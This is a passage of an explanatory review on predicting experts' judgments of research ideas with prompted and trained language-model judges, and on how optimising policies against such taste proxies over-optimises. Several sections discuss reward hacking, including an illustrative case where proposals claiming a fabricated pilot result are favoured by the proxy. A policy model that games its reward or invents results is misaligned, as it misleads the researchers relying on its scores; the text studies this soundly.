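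Together with the results from TIGER and from Bao and colleagues, this favours predicting individuals' preferences when each person has supplied enough ratings. It is still unclear how many are enough. A model trained on two thousand of PhD 1's ratings predicted PhD 1's preferences only slightly better than PhD 2's model did. With 50 ratings per person, a sensible compromise might be to train one model on everyone's ratings and tell it whose preferences to predict, much as Bao and colleagues did with each scientist's hypotheses.

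### Prompting a language model to judge

Bao and colleagues also ran the largest direct comparison between training and prompting. They tested prompted judges on 5,000 pairs, enough to keep sampling error to only about 1.4 percentage points either way. The judges were three older models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web.

When the judges scored each hypothesis separately, they got 30% to 55% of pairs right. Many of these results are worse than guessing because the judges often gave both hypotheses the same middling score, which counted as a mistake. Telling them to use extreme scores made little difference. They got 53% to 61% right when asked directly which hypothesis was better, but their answers changed substantially when the order of the hypotheses or the wording of the question changed.

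The best prompted judge reached 59% on feasibility and 61% on both probability and novelty. The trained models for biology and social science beat it by three to eight points, a modest gain for models trained on thousands of scientists' ratings. The single reward model for all fields reached 57% on feasibility in biology, slightly below the best prompted judge's 59% across fields.

TASTE tested newer models on AI safety proposals. Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the same rubric as the human raters and asked them to predict which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. Each model wrote about 100 words of reasoning and gave a probability. The team averaged each model's probabilities over both orders of the proposals, with and without the research question that had prompted them.

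Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Opus 5, the newest model tested, scored 51%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%. The human figure was 77%. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%, so most differences between the models are too small to interpret.

The scores as a group look much like guessing. They average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. If 19 models guessed independently, their scores would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and the best of them would score about 60% on average. The comparison is rough because real models' errors are not independent, but it means Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence of skill by itself.

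Other results are stronger evidence for Fable 5. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues increased its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering. Its accuracy also rose when it scored proposals one at a time, from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats. Both formats used the same 92 pairs, though, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

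The gap between Fable 5 and the human raters is also less certain than it appears from the headline figures. Excluding the four most repeated proposals leaves 52 pairs, on which Fable 5 scored 62% and human agreement was about 70%. With so few pairs, that difference of about eight points could be due to chance.

### What the prompt contains

Baig and colleagues also varied what the models saw. In one condition they provided the rubric, in another they provided researchers' ratings and comments from other prompts, and in a third they provided both:

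| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |

The rubric helped all five models, especially Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Examples helped Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol but seemed to hurt Opus 5. Kimi K3's 66% is higher than the main result of 60%, which uses the rubric alone. But it is the highest score among many combinations of model and prompt, so it probably overstates how well Kimi K3 would do on new pairs.

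The models often used the examples to find simple rules about individual raters. One model predicted a researcher's next preference from patterns in earlier ratings: the researcher usually gave a 3, marked down ideas that relied on synthetic data, and liked concrete security measurements. Baig and colleagues regard this as overfitting because they want to measure general research judgment. A group that wants to predict one researcher's preferences may need the model to learn exactly these habits. Predictions based on them could still fail on a new topic, or if the researcher disliked the synthetic-data ideas for some other reason.

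The wording of the task can matter as much as the examples. Without examples, Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict the researcher's preference and 62% when asked for its own. The prompt contained no specific information about the researcher, so the model had little basis for imitating that person. Fable 5 scored 60% with either wording.

### Biases in prompted judges

Reversing the order of two proposals changed Fable 5's probabilities by an average of 4 percentage points and Qwen3.7-Max's by 25. Some of this is randomness, since Qwen3.7-Max's answers moved by 16 points when Baig and colleagues asked again in the same order. Averaging over both orders removes any consistent preference for the first or second position, but it doesn't make a model better at judging the proposals. Models whose answers depended more on order still tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.46).

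Prompted judges also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. Under the rubric, raters were supposed to ignore this because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations still relied mainly on this, compared with 5% when the questions were different. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points.

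This bias matters because a researcher choosing among proposals usually compares several answers to one question. Fable 5 got 69% of pairs right when the two proposals answered different questions, but only 31% when they answered the same question and it could see that question. Hiding the question raised the 31% to 47%, which is about chance. TASTE has only 18 same-question pairs, so the 31% and 47% are very uncertain, but nearly all the models scored at or below 50% on these pairs with the question visible. An overall score based mostly on other pairs may therefore be a poor guide to how well a judge would choose between answers to the same question.

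The models also weighed the merits of proposals differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' judgements of importance correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgements of novelty correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) and hardly at all with their own.

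The models apparently had useful information about novelty that their choices did not reflect. A researcher could instead ask a language model to score each quality separately, then use a small set of ratings to learn how much weight the expert gives to each. This would require learning three weights instead of millions or billions. Baig and colleagues did not test such a predictor, and the correlations might be lower on new proposals.

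### Did the raters and models have enough to work with?

Some readers of the TASTE project summary objected that the test gave both people and models too little time and information. People spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. These readers argued that neither gave a considered opinion, so the comparison is weak evidence of what either could do with proper preparation.

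The objection is fair, particularly about the raters, who sometimes disagreed because one of them did not know about earlier work. But preparing the models better would not necessarily raise their scores. If a rater liked a proposal without knowing that somebody had already done the work, a model that found the earlier paper might reject the proposal, and the benchmark would count that as an error. The raters would also need more time to show what careful judgment looks like.

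Another reader pointed out that the researchers discussed their judgments while the models could not. A member of the team replied that a good reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a scripted discussion. He accepted that it would be more precise to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked, and he expected that a better setup around the models could improve their scores. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning effort, which supports his point about thinking time, but most of the other models did not.

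### Judges trained on public records

Some groups avoid the shortage of expert ratings by using existing records. Gu and colleagues cite *LLMs Learn Scientific Taste from Institutional Traces Across the Social Sciences* (2026), which uses publication records, and another study that trains a judge on citations. AlphaResearch, an AI system that searches for new algorithms, uses a reward model that was trained on peer reviews and has a reported accuracy of 72%.

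Publication records, review scores and citation counts are plentiful, but they measure something other than an expert's preferences. A publication record shows which papers journals accepted, and a review score shows what a reviewer thought of a finished paper. Both depend on the results and the writing as well as the idea, so a good proposal can lead to a rejected paper if the experiment fails or the write-up is unclear. Citations also depend on how many people work on the topic and how early the paper appeared.

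Public records also leave out ideas nobody pursued and many results nobody published. Bao and colleagues found that about 74% of paper abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science reported no null result, such as a treatment having no effect. A judge trained on such records would see few negative findings and might undervalue a proposal to test whether a popular claim is false.

Such a judge could still be a useful starting point. It may learn to recognise obvious weaknesses that most experts would also notice, and a group could then adjust it with the few ratings it has. But the group would need its own researchers' ratings to measure how well the judge predicts their preferences, because the 72% score is for predicting reviewers.

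### Why the accuracy figures are not comparable

Pair accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are in the test, so the reported figures of 80% for TIGER, 69% for Bao and colleagues and 60% for TASTE's best model are not a reliable way to rank these methods. Suppose a reward model's estimate of the gap between two proposals has a random error with a standard deviation of two rating points. The same model will order 60% of pairs correctly if the true gap is half a point, 69% if it is one point, 84% if it is two and 93% if it is three.

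The three main test sets differ in several ways:

| Study | Source of the ideas | Pairs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Five language models of very different ability | Ideas for the same request with different ratings |
| Bao and colleagues | 26 language models, with dissimilar hypotheses chosen for each paper | Hypotheses for the same paper, without pairs that could be deduced from others |
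| Baig and colleagues | One language model, after several rounds of filtering | Proposals rated at least two points apart by a confident rater, mostly for different questions |

TIGER's pairs may be easier because a strong generator's idea is often paired with a weak one's. TASTE's two-point gap should also make its pairs easier, though the earlier filtering of proposals for quality has the opposite effect. Bao and colleagues left out the pairs that can be deduced from others, which removes many of the largest gaps. Adding or subtracting a few points can't correct for all these differences.

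The scoring rules differ too. TIGER counts a predicted tie as a mistake, while TASTE gives half credit for a probability of exactly 50%, so a judge that always called two proposals equal would score 0% under TIGER's rule and 50% under TASTE's. TIGER's reward models reached 92% when predicting the ratings of Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, far above their accuracy on the PhD researchers. That may be because a language model's ratings are easier to predict, but those tests also excluded near-ties and gave the reward models access to the literature.

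A group choosing a taste model should therefore test the candidate models on the same pairs, drawn from the kind of proposals it wants to rank. If one generator will write 80 answers to the same question, the researcher should rate some of those answers, and the group should check which model best predicts those ratings. With 100 independent pairs, each accuracy estimate would have a margin of error of plus or minus eight to ten percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a model that is right 75% of the time from one that is guessing, but often not enough to choose between two models that both work.

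## Why optimising against the proxy fails, and how the number of ratings matters

A proxy that orders 77% of pairs correctly can be very useful for picking one proposal out of ten, yet worse than choosing at random when picking one out of a hundred. The result depends on the kind of errors it makes. Random errors usually just make selection less effective, but if the proxy consistently overrates some kind of bad proposal, selecting the top scorer from a large pool will favour that kind. More expert ratings help with both problems, because they make the proxy less noisy and make it more likely that an expert has already marked down an example of each flaw.

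### What random errors cost

Suppose that true quality and the proxy's scores both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. Measure each in standard deviations from its average, so that a proposal at +1 is better than about 84% of the others. The correlation ρ between the two is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for a useless one. If they are jointly normal, ρ also fixes the pair accuracy:

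pair accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This rearranges Greiner's relation, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) uses to convert one measure of correlation into another. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.31, and 77% to about 0.75.

A proposal that the proxy places z standard deviations above average is, on average, only ρz above average in true quality. The highest of ten scores averages 1.54 standard deviations, a figure that comes from numerical tables because, as *Sampling with Costs* (2015) notes, there is no general formula for it. The true gain from best-of-10 is therefore ρ × 1.54. The same calculation for larger batches gives these gains, in standard deviations of true quality:

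| Pair accuracy | ρ | Best-of-10 | Best-of-80 | Best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.82 | 2.43 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.43 | 3.24 |

Picking from 80 proposals with the 77% proxy is as good as a perfect choice among 18, and with the 60% proxy it is about as good as a perfect choice among two or three. Both gains keep growing with the number of proposals, so a weak proxy of this kind wastes most of the search but never makes the result worse than a random pick.

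Selecting on a weak proxy makes the improvement look much larger than it is. Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed error, the share of the score's rise that is real equals the gold reward's share of the score's variance. That share is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the score and the gold reward. It is 56% for the 77%-accurate proxy and about 10% for the 60%-accurate one. The weaker proxy's score therefore rises about ten times as much as the gold reward, but selecting on it still helps.

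These correlations only roughly describe the taste models that researchers have tested. The formula assumes randomly chosen pairs, so a 60% score on TASTE's filtered pairs implies a ρ below 0.31, although allowing for label errors would raise the estimate. Only the human raters reached 77% on TASTE, though TIGER's reward model for its first researcher came close on TIGER's own test.

A reward model's accuracy is also a better guide to how well it works in best-of-N selection than in reinforcement learning. The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared the accuracy of 113 reward models with their performance in other tasks and found that accuracy strongly predicted how well best-of-N worked. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that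 ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. One reason is that training depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so a policy has little to learn from a reward model that ranks its current outputs correctly but gives them nearly equal scores.

### What a consistent error does

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that 1% of the policy's proposals claim a promising pilot result that nobody obtained, and that the 77% proxy scores all of them above every honest proposal. Their true quality is −2, worse than about 98% of the honest proposals. Among the honest proposals, the proxy still has a ρ of 0.75.

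If a batch contains at least one flawed proposal, the proxy picks a flawed one. If it contains none, the researcher gets the usual gain. With m standing for the average highest score in a batch of N, the average true quality of the selected proposal is:

0.99^N × 0.75 × m − 2 × (1 − 0.99^N)

| N | Chance of a flawed proposal in the batch | True quality without the flaw | True quality with the flaw |
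|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 39% | 1.69 | 0.23 |
| 80 | 55% | 1.82 | −0.29 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.88 | −0.58 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 2.43 | −2.00 |

True quality peaks when N is about 11, and shortly after N = 60 the selected proposal is worse on average than one picked at random. The proxy's score keeps rising as N increases. A group that watched only the score would conclude that best-of-1,000 was its best setting, even though nearly every proposal selected at that setting would contain a fabricated pilot result.

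An accuracy test would barely reveal the flaw. Only about 2% of random pairs include a flawed proposal, and getting nearly all of those wrong lowers pair accuracy from 77% to about 75.5%, a difference too small to detect with 92 pairs or even a thousand. The errors do so much damage because selection concentrates on the top of the ranking, where they all are.

With only 50 rated proposals, the number behind TASTE's 92 final pairs, there is a 61% chance that none has the flaw, in which case the ratings contain no evidence against it. With 300, the chance of missing the flaw falls to 5%, and a set of 2,000, like TIGER's, would contain about 20 examples. Even if the flaw appears, the reward model has to learn that the false claim is what the expert disliked, which is hard from one or two examples. There may also be more than one flaw. If ten different flaws each appeared independently in 1%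 of proposals, there would be only about a 60% chance that 300 rated proposals included at least one example of each.

Reinforcement learning can exploit such a flaw more thoroughly than best-of-N selection can. If 1% of the original policy's proposals have the flaw, a policy that wrote only flawed proposals would diverge from the original by log(100), or 4.6 nats, which is less than best-of-1,000 selection does. Training can also gradually reinforce a behaviour that the original policy showed too rarely for best-of-N to find. Stopping early or otherwise limiting the optimisation would help, but the group would need to know roughly where true quality peaked.

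### When random errors are extreme

Whether random errors can undo the gain depends on their distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a proxy that equals true value plus error. Stronger optimisation can bring unlimited improvement if the error is independent of true value, true value has no upper limit, and both are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly. If the error is heavy-tailed, with extreme values that stay fairly common, the average true value of the top-scoring outputs can fall back to that of unselected outputs.

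When the proxy's errors are normally distributed, an extremely high score usually means that the output is good and the proxy also overrated it. When the errors are heavy-tailed, such a score most likely comes from one enormous error, so it provides almost no information about the output's quality. Heavy selection then brings no benefit, although it doesn't do active harm as it does with the 1% flaw.

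Under other assumptions, optimising the proxy can do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the proxy can become negatively correlated with the goal when errors follow a power law, a particularly heavy-tailed distribution. If the chance of extreme errors also depends on the output's quality, the expected true value can fall without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

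Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. The researchers then searched for text sequences that would get extreme scores and found only small increases. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the scores could look normal for other reasons, and Kwa and colleagues warn that real errors are probably not independent of quality. Both reward models were also general-purpose, so the results may not hold for one trained on a few hundred expert ratings.

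### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in 2022. Their gold reward model had 6 billion weights, and the proxies trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. The policy they optimised against each proxy answered general requests.

One of their examples is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With best-of-10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model scored it 0.48. With best-of-100, it picked a rambling answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With best-of-30,000, it picked an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on a single question can be erratic, and the curves become smooth only after averaging over many questions.

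Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the averages well. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. The gain in gold reward is then:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how fast gold reward improves at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. In the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence because KL divergence is d². If the peak came at best-of-100, or 3.6 nats, it would take about 5 million samples to lose the whole gain. This decline is much gentler than in the 1% example, where a single flaw beats every honest proposal. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

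Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000 and found that the formula had predicted the new results accurately. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of improvement or damage, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' curves looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

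"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the two constants mainly to different kinds of error. Random error lowers a, because optimisation partly selects answers that scored well by luck. The paper suggests that b comes mostly from the policy producing answers unlike those in the training comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and optimisation would lengthen answers past the point where it helped. Larger reward models had a lower b, which fits the idea that they generalise better. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

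With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on new pairs, when guessing gives 0.693. Four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold reward unchanged. However, training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and did much better.

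That threshold need not apply to current models. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3-generation models, and they mention internal results that contradicted their finding that larger models needed just as much data as smaller ones to start improving. TIGER's newer reward models learned from at most 3,200 pairs per researcher and did far better than chance, even if part of that came from recognising each idea's generator. A stronger starting model has already learned a good deal about what makes a proposal good, so it needs to learn less from expert ratings.

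### The same curve without a reward model

Developers can also train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), training raises the probability of each preferred output relative to the rejected one, compared with their probabilities under the original policy. Over-optimisation may still occur, even though there is no proxy score for the policy to exploit.

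In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion weights to summarise online posts. GPT-4 judged how often the results beat the summaries in the dataset. As the researchers let the policy move further from its starting point, the win rate again rose and then fell. With the loosest limits on this movement, it peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted these curves too.

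Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how loosely a set of preference pairs constrains the policy. Suppose there are three possible proposals, A, B and C, and the ratings contain just two labels, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. The best fit is to treat A and B equally. A policy that writes each of them half the time fits perfectly, but so does one that writes A and B equally rarely and nearly always writes C, which no expert has seen. Both policies have the same training loss. When the researchers trained small models on a simplified task with a single preference pair, they found that probability did shift to outputs outside the data.

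Expert ratings of research ideas share both features of this example. Raters often contradict each other, and a few hundred ratings cover a tiny fraction of the proposals a policy could write. A separate reward model also has to extrapolate to unrated proposals, but the group can at least inspect its scores before training a policy on them.

### A limit on what M comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model of selection. Imagine a huge collection of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A new request makes each response usable with probability p. Before the request arrives, someone has compared M pairs of responses. A policy may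 use those labels in any way, but it can move at most K nats from a base policy that was chosen without knowing the rewards. Its average gain over the base policy then satisfies:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The min picks the smaller of the two terms, so the limit comes from whichever is scarcer, divergence or data.

The K term comes from the rarity of very good responses. Under the base policy, rewards follow a bell curve, and a policy can raise its average only by giving more probability to the upper end. Shifting the whole curve up by g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of g²/2 nats from the base policy. The proof shows that no other way of redistributing probability achieves the same gain with less divergence, so K nats allow a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations. For example, a gain of 2 standard deviations requires two nats, and doubling that gain requires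 eight. Gao and colleagues measured the same square-root growth before over-optimisation set in.

The second term, which depends on M, comes from counting the labelled responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and because the rewards are independent, the labels contain no information about any other response. Picking an unlabelled response is therefore no better than picking at random. About 2pM of the labelled responses are usable for the new request. Even with their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than choose the best of them, or fall back on an average response if they were all worse than average. The average maximum of n independent normal values is at most σ√(2 log n), which gives the second term. The extra 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the fallback.

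Aouad and colleagues also show that the limit is nearly achievable. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) responses once, which uses all M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking of those responses. Choosing the highest-ranked usable response within the divergence budget then comes within a factor of √2 of the limit when K and M are large. The method still works if the labels contain random mistakes, because each response is compared many times and its share of wins becomes a reliable score, but it needs more comparisons for the mistakes to average out.

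The meaning of p is less obvious. In the model, it is the share of all responses that suit a given request, but Aouad and colleagues describe it as a stylised measure of how well preference data carries over from one request to another. If p is 1, every comparison is relevant to every new request. If p is 0.01, only one labelled response in a hundred helps. Here is the limit for TASTE's 92 pairs and for 300,000 comparisons, assuming that divergence is not the constraint:

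| Comparisons (M) | p | log(1 + 2pM), in nats | Largest possible gain | Best-of-N with the same divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1 | 5.2 | 3.23σ | about 500 |
| 92 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.44σ | about 7 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 13.3 | 5.16σ | about 1.6 million |
| 300,000 | 0.01 | 8.7 | 4.17σ | about 16,000 |

Having 3,000 times as much data raises the limit by only 60% when p is 1, but almost triples it when p is 0.01. The third column is roughly the divergence budget that Aouad and colleagues recommend. A smaller budget leaves some possible gain unused, while a larger one cannot raise the limit and the policy increasingly optimises for the proxy's errors. With 92 comparisons that carry over poorly, the recommended budget corresponds to around best-of-7.

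TASTE's pairs would do worse than the table suggests, because they cover only 50 proposals instead of 184. Replacing 2M with 50 lowers the limits to 2.80σ and 0.90σ. For the same number of pairs, comparing more distinct proposals raises the limit but makes each proposal's rank less certain.

All of these figures are upper limits, and some are too high to matter. A perfect judge picking from 80 proposals gains only 2.43 standard deviations, so a limit of 3.23 does not restrict it. The formula also cannot be used to estimate how good an actual reward model trained on 92 pairs would be, or to predict when gold reward will start to fall.

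### Testing the formula

To test whether real reward models follow the predicted pattern, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the gold reward. They took 1,000 requests that people had made to chatbots, roughly a third of them about coding, and generated 600 responses to each. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per request and 300,000 in total. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on growing portions of the data, from 600 comparisons to the full set.

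Each proxy selected from N responses, up to 8,192, to each of 128 new requests. For each number of comparisons, M, Aouad and colleagues found the N at which average gold reward peaked and recorded that peak. They then fitted different functions of M to the peaks, each with two free constants. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Each tenfold increase in comparisons therefore raises the peak by a little less than the one before.

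The exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 99.2% for √(log M), and it fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two functions are nearly proportional over this range, so ten dataset sizes are barely enough to tell them apart. √(log M) fit the larger proxies better when the labels were noise-free, but the evidence was weaker with noisy labels.

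The noisy labels are the closest the experiment came to human raters. Aouad and colleagues flipped labels at random, more often when the two responses had similar gold rewards, until 33.6% of them were wrong. Two people who independently made that many mistakes would agree about 55% of the time, close to the 56.8% that *Ideation Arena* found for experts judging research ideas. The pattern still held, which is encouraging for groups with unreliable ratings, although flipped labels average out and disagreements over priorities do not.

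Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no policy. Instead of running reinforcement learning, they reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses to match the proportions an ideally trained policy would produce. The test therefore covers only responses the original policy already writes, and it would miss any new flaw that a policy developed during training. They list human preferences and trained policies as future work.

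The experiment also tests only the shape of the curve, not the limit. In the theoretical model, labels give no information about responses outside the compared pairs, but every response in the test was new. Any gain there must have come from the proxies learning general features of good answers, which the model represents only through p. Nobody measured p, and the two free constants in each fit would absorb its effect. The 1.44σ limit for 92 pairs therefore depends on a guess about how well one research proposal's rating helps predict another's, which could vary a great deal between a narrow speciality and a whole field.

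Small datasets matter most for expert ratings, but the test provides the least evidence about them. The smallest proxy dataset had 600 comparisons from only two requests, and training used all of them in a single weight update. Even that dataset covered 1,200 different responses. An expert would need 120 hours to read that many research proposals at TASTE's pace of six minutes each.

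## What happens to research ideas selected or trained against a taste model

Gao and colleagues could plot gold reward throughout a run because they computed it with a model. When gold reward is a researcher's opinion, the evidence is usually a few dozen comparisons made after training. These can show whether the final ideas are good, but not whether ideas from halfway through training were better. TIGER is the closest match to the case of a researcher with 80 proposals to read, because Gu and colleagues trained policies against reward models of individual researchers and then had the same researchers judge the results.

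### How TIGER trains a policy

Gu and colleagues trained five policies from Qwen3-8B, one for each of the two PhD researchers and one for each of the three language models that had rated the same ideas. They used 324 of the 400 requests for training and kept the other 76 for testing. Nobody rated new ideas during training, whereas the researchers would have done so if training had taken place in rounds.

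Each update uses 48 requests, and the training program handles each one as follows:

1. The policy reads the request and a literature review and writes eight ideas, each with a title, a description and a summary.
2. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, rewrites each idea in plain language. Its instructions are to remove promotional wording and unsupported certainty but keep the scientific content.
3. The researcher's reward model, whose weights no longer change, scores the rewritten idea.
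4. A second copy of Qwen3.8-27B, the quality judge, reads the original idea. It gives 0 to 4 points each for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and every point lost costs a quarter of a point of reward.
5. The program subtracts 2 points for an invalid format and up to 2 points for an idea longer than 2,000 characters.
6. The program adjusts the policy's weights to make the better ideas more likely.

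The quality penalties can total 5 points. The PhD researchers' ratings span only 4 points (−2 to 2), while the language models' total scores span 7 (0 to 7). The same penalties therefore have more effect on the PhD researchers' policies, where a good mark from the quality judge can matter more than the researcher's predicted taste.

The last step uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each idea with the others written for the same request:

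advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the eight ideas get rewards of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.0, 2.5, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5. The average is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the best idea has an advantage of 1.67 and the worst has −1.67. The program raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in the ideas with positive advantages and lowers it in the others. It stops raising a token's probability once it is 28% higher than when the policy generated the ideas, and stops lowering it once it is 20% lower. This limit resets with each update, so it does not restrict how far the policy can move in total.

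Dividing by the standard deviation means the advantages would be exactly the same if the eight rewards were only a hundredth as far apart. When a policy's ideas become very similar, tiny errors in the reward model's scores can therefore affect training as strongly as real differences in quality did earlier. Gu and colleagues also set the penalty on KL divergence to zero, so the quality, format and length penalties are the only restraint built into the reward.

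### Higher scores and judged preferences

After training, each judge chose between ideas from its own policy and ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. Gu and colleagues report taste scores for the three policies trained on language models' preferences. The 95% intervals below follow from the number of comparisons:

| Judge | Average taste score, before and after | Pairs won against GPT-4.1 | 95% interval |
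|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.00 to 4.57 | 46 of 76 (61%) | 49% to 71% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.75 to 4.85 | 52 of 76 (68%) | 57% to 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.64 to 4.77 | 43 of 76 (57%) | 45% to 67% |
| PhD 1 | not reported | 19 of 30 (63%) | 46% to 78% |
| PhD 2 | not reported | 17 of 30 (57%) | 39% to 73% |

The Haiku-aligned policy's taste score rose twice as much as the Terra-aligned policy's, but it won a smaller share of its comparisons. This is not clear evidence of over-optimisation, because the taste scores compare each policy with its own earlier version, while the win rates compare it with GPT-4.1. If the untrained Qwen3-8B would lose four out of five comparisons with GPT-4.1, winning 57% is a large improvement.

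Only the Terra-aligned policy was compared with the untrained model it started from. Terra preferred the trained policy's ideas in 60 of 76 pairs (79%, interval 69% to 87%), so in this case the higher proxy score did come with ideas that the judge preferred.

The human results are much less certain. If PhD 1 had no preference, the policy would win 19 or more of 30 comparisons about 10% of the time. Across both researchers, the policy won 36 of 60 comparisons, with an interval from 47% to 71%, which is also compatible with no preference. A researcher would need to judge more than 400 pairs to have a good chance of confirming a true preference of 57%. GPT-4.1 is also a weaker opponent than GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote a fifth of the ideas in TIGER's rating pool.

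In one published example, the request was about environments in which AI systems learn to use tools. The untrained model proposed a framework with "evolving state and multi-agent interaction", which scored 3.27. The Haiku-aligned policy's idea, a controlled comparison between environments that check changes with programmed rules and environments that only describe them in text, scored 4.64. The second idea is an improvement in that it is clearer about what a researcher would test. It also names ten existing systems and benchmarks, while the first names none, but only someone who knows those systems could tell whether the references are appropriate.

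Training may also magnify small differences between reward models. The reward models trained on Gemini's and Haiku's ratings were nearly interchangeable at ordering existing ideas, but after policies were trained against them, each judge preferred its own policy to the other's in 19 of 30 pairs. The combined 38 of 60 is borderline evidence. Gemini's preference for its own policy over Terra's was much clearer, at 29 of 30. Gu and colleagues used only language models as judges in these comparisons, so we do not know whether PhD 1 would prefer their own policy to PhD 2's.

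### Training on the taste score alone

Gu and colleagues also retrained the Terra-aligned policy three times, each time leaving out one part of the reward. Terra, itself a language model, then chose between each variant and the full system on the 76 test requests.

They did not compare the variants with the untrained model, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate. The full system beat the untrained model at odds of 60 to 16 (3.75) and beat the variant without the quality judge at odds of 69 to 7 (9.86). Dividing the first number by the second gives that variant odds of 0.38 against the untrained model, or a 28% chance of winning. The same calculation for the others gives:

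| Policy | Full system preferred | Estimated chance of beating the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | | 79% (measured) |
| Without neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 (59%) | 72% |
| Without the reward model | 51 of 76 (67%) | 65% |
| Without the quality judge | 69 of 76 (91%) | 28% |

The last row is probably the best available evidence that over-optimisation harms research ideas. That policy trained on the taste score with only the format and length penalties as restraints. Terra apparently liked its ideas less than the starting model's, even though the reward model had learned from Terra's ratings. But the 95% interval for the 28% runs from 13% to 50%, and the estimate assumes that preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula. A direct comparison would need only 76 more judgments.

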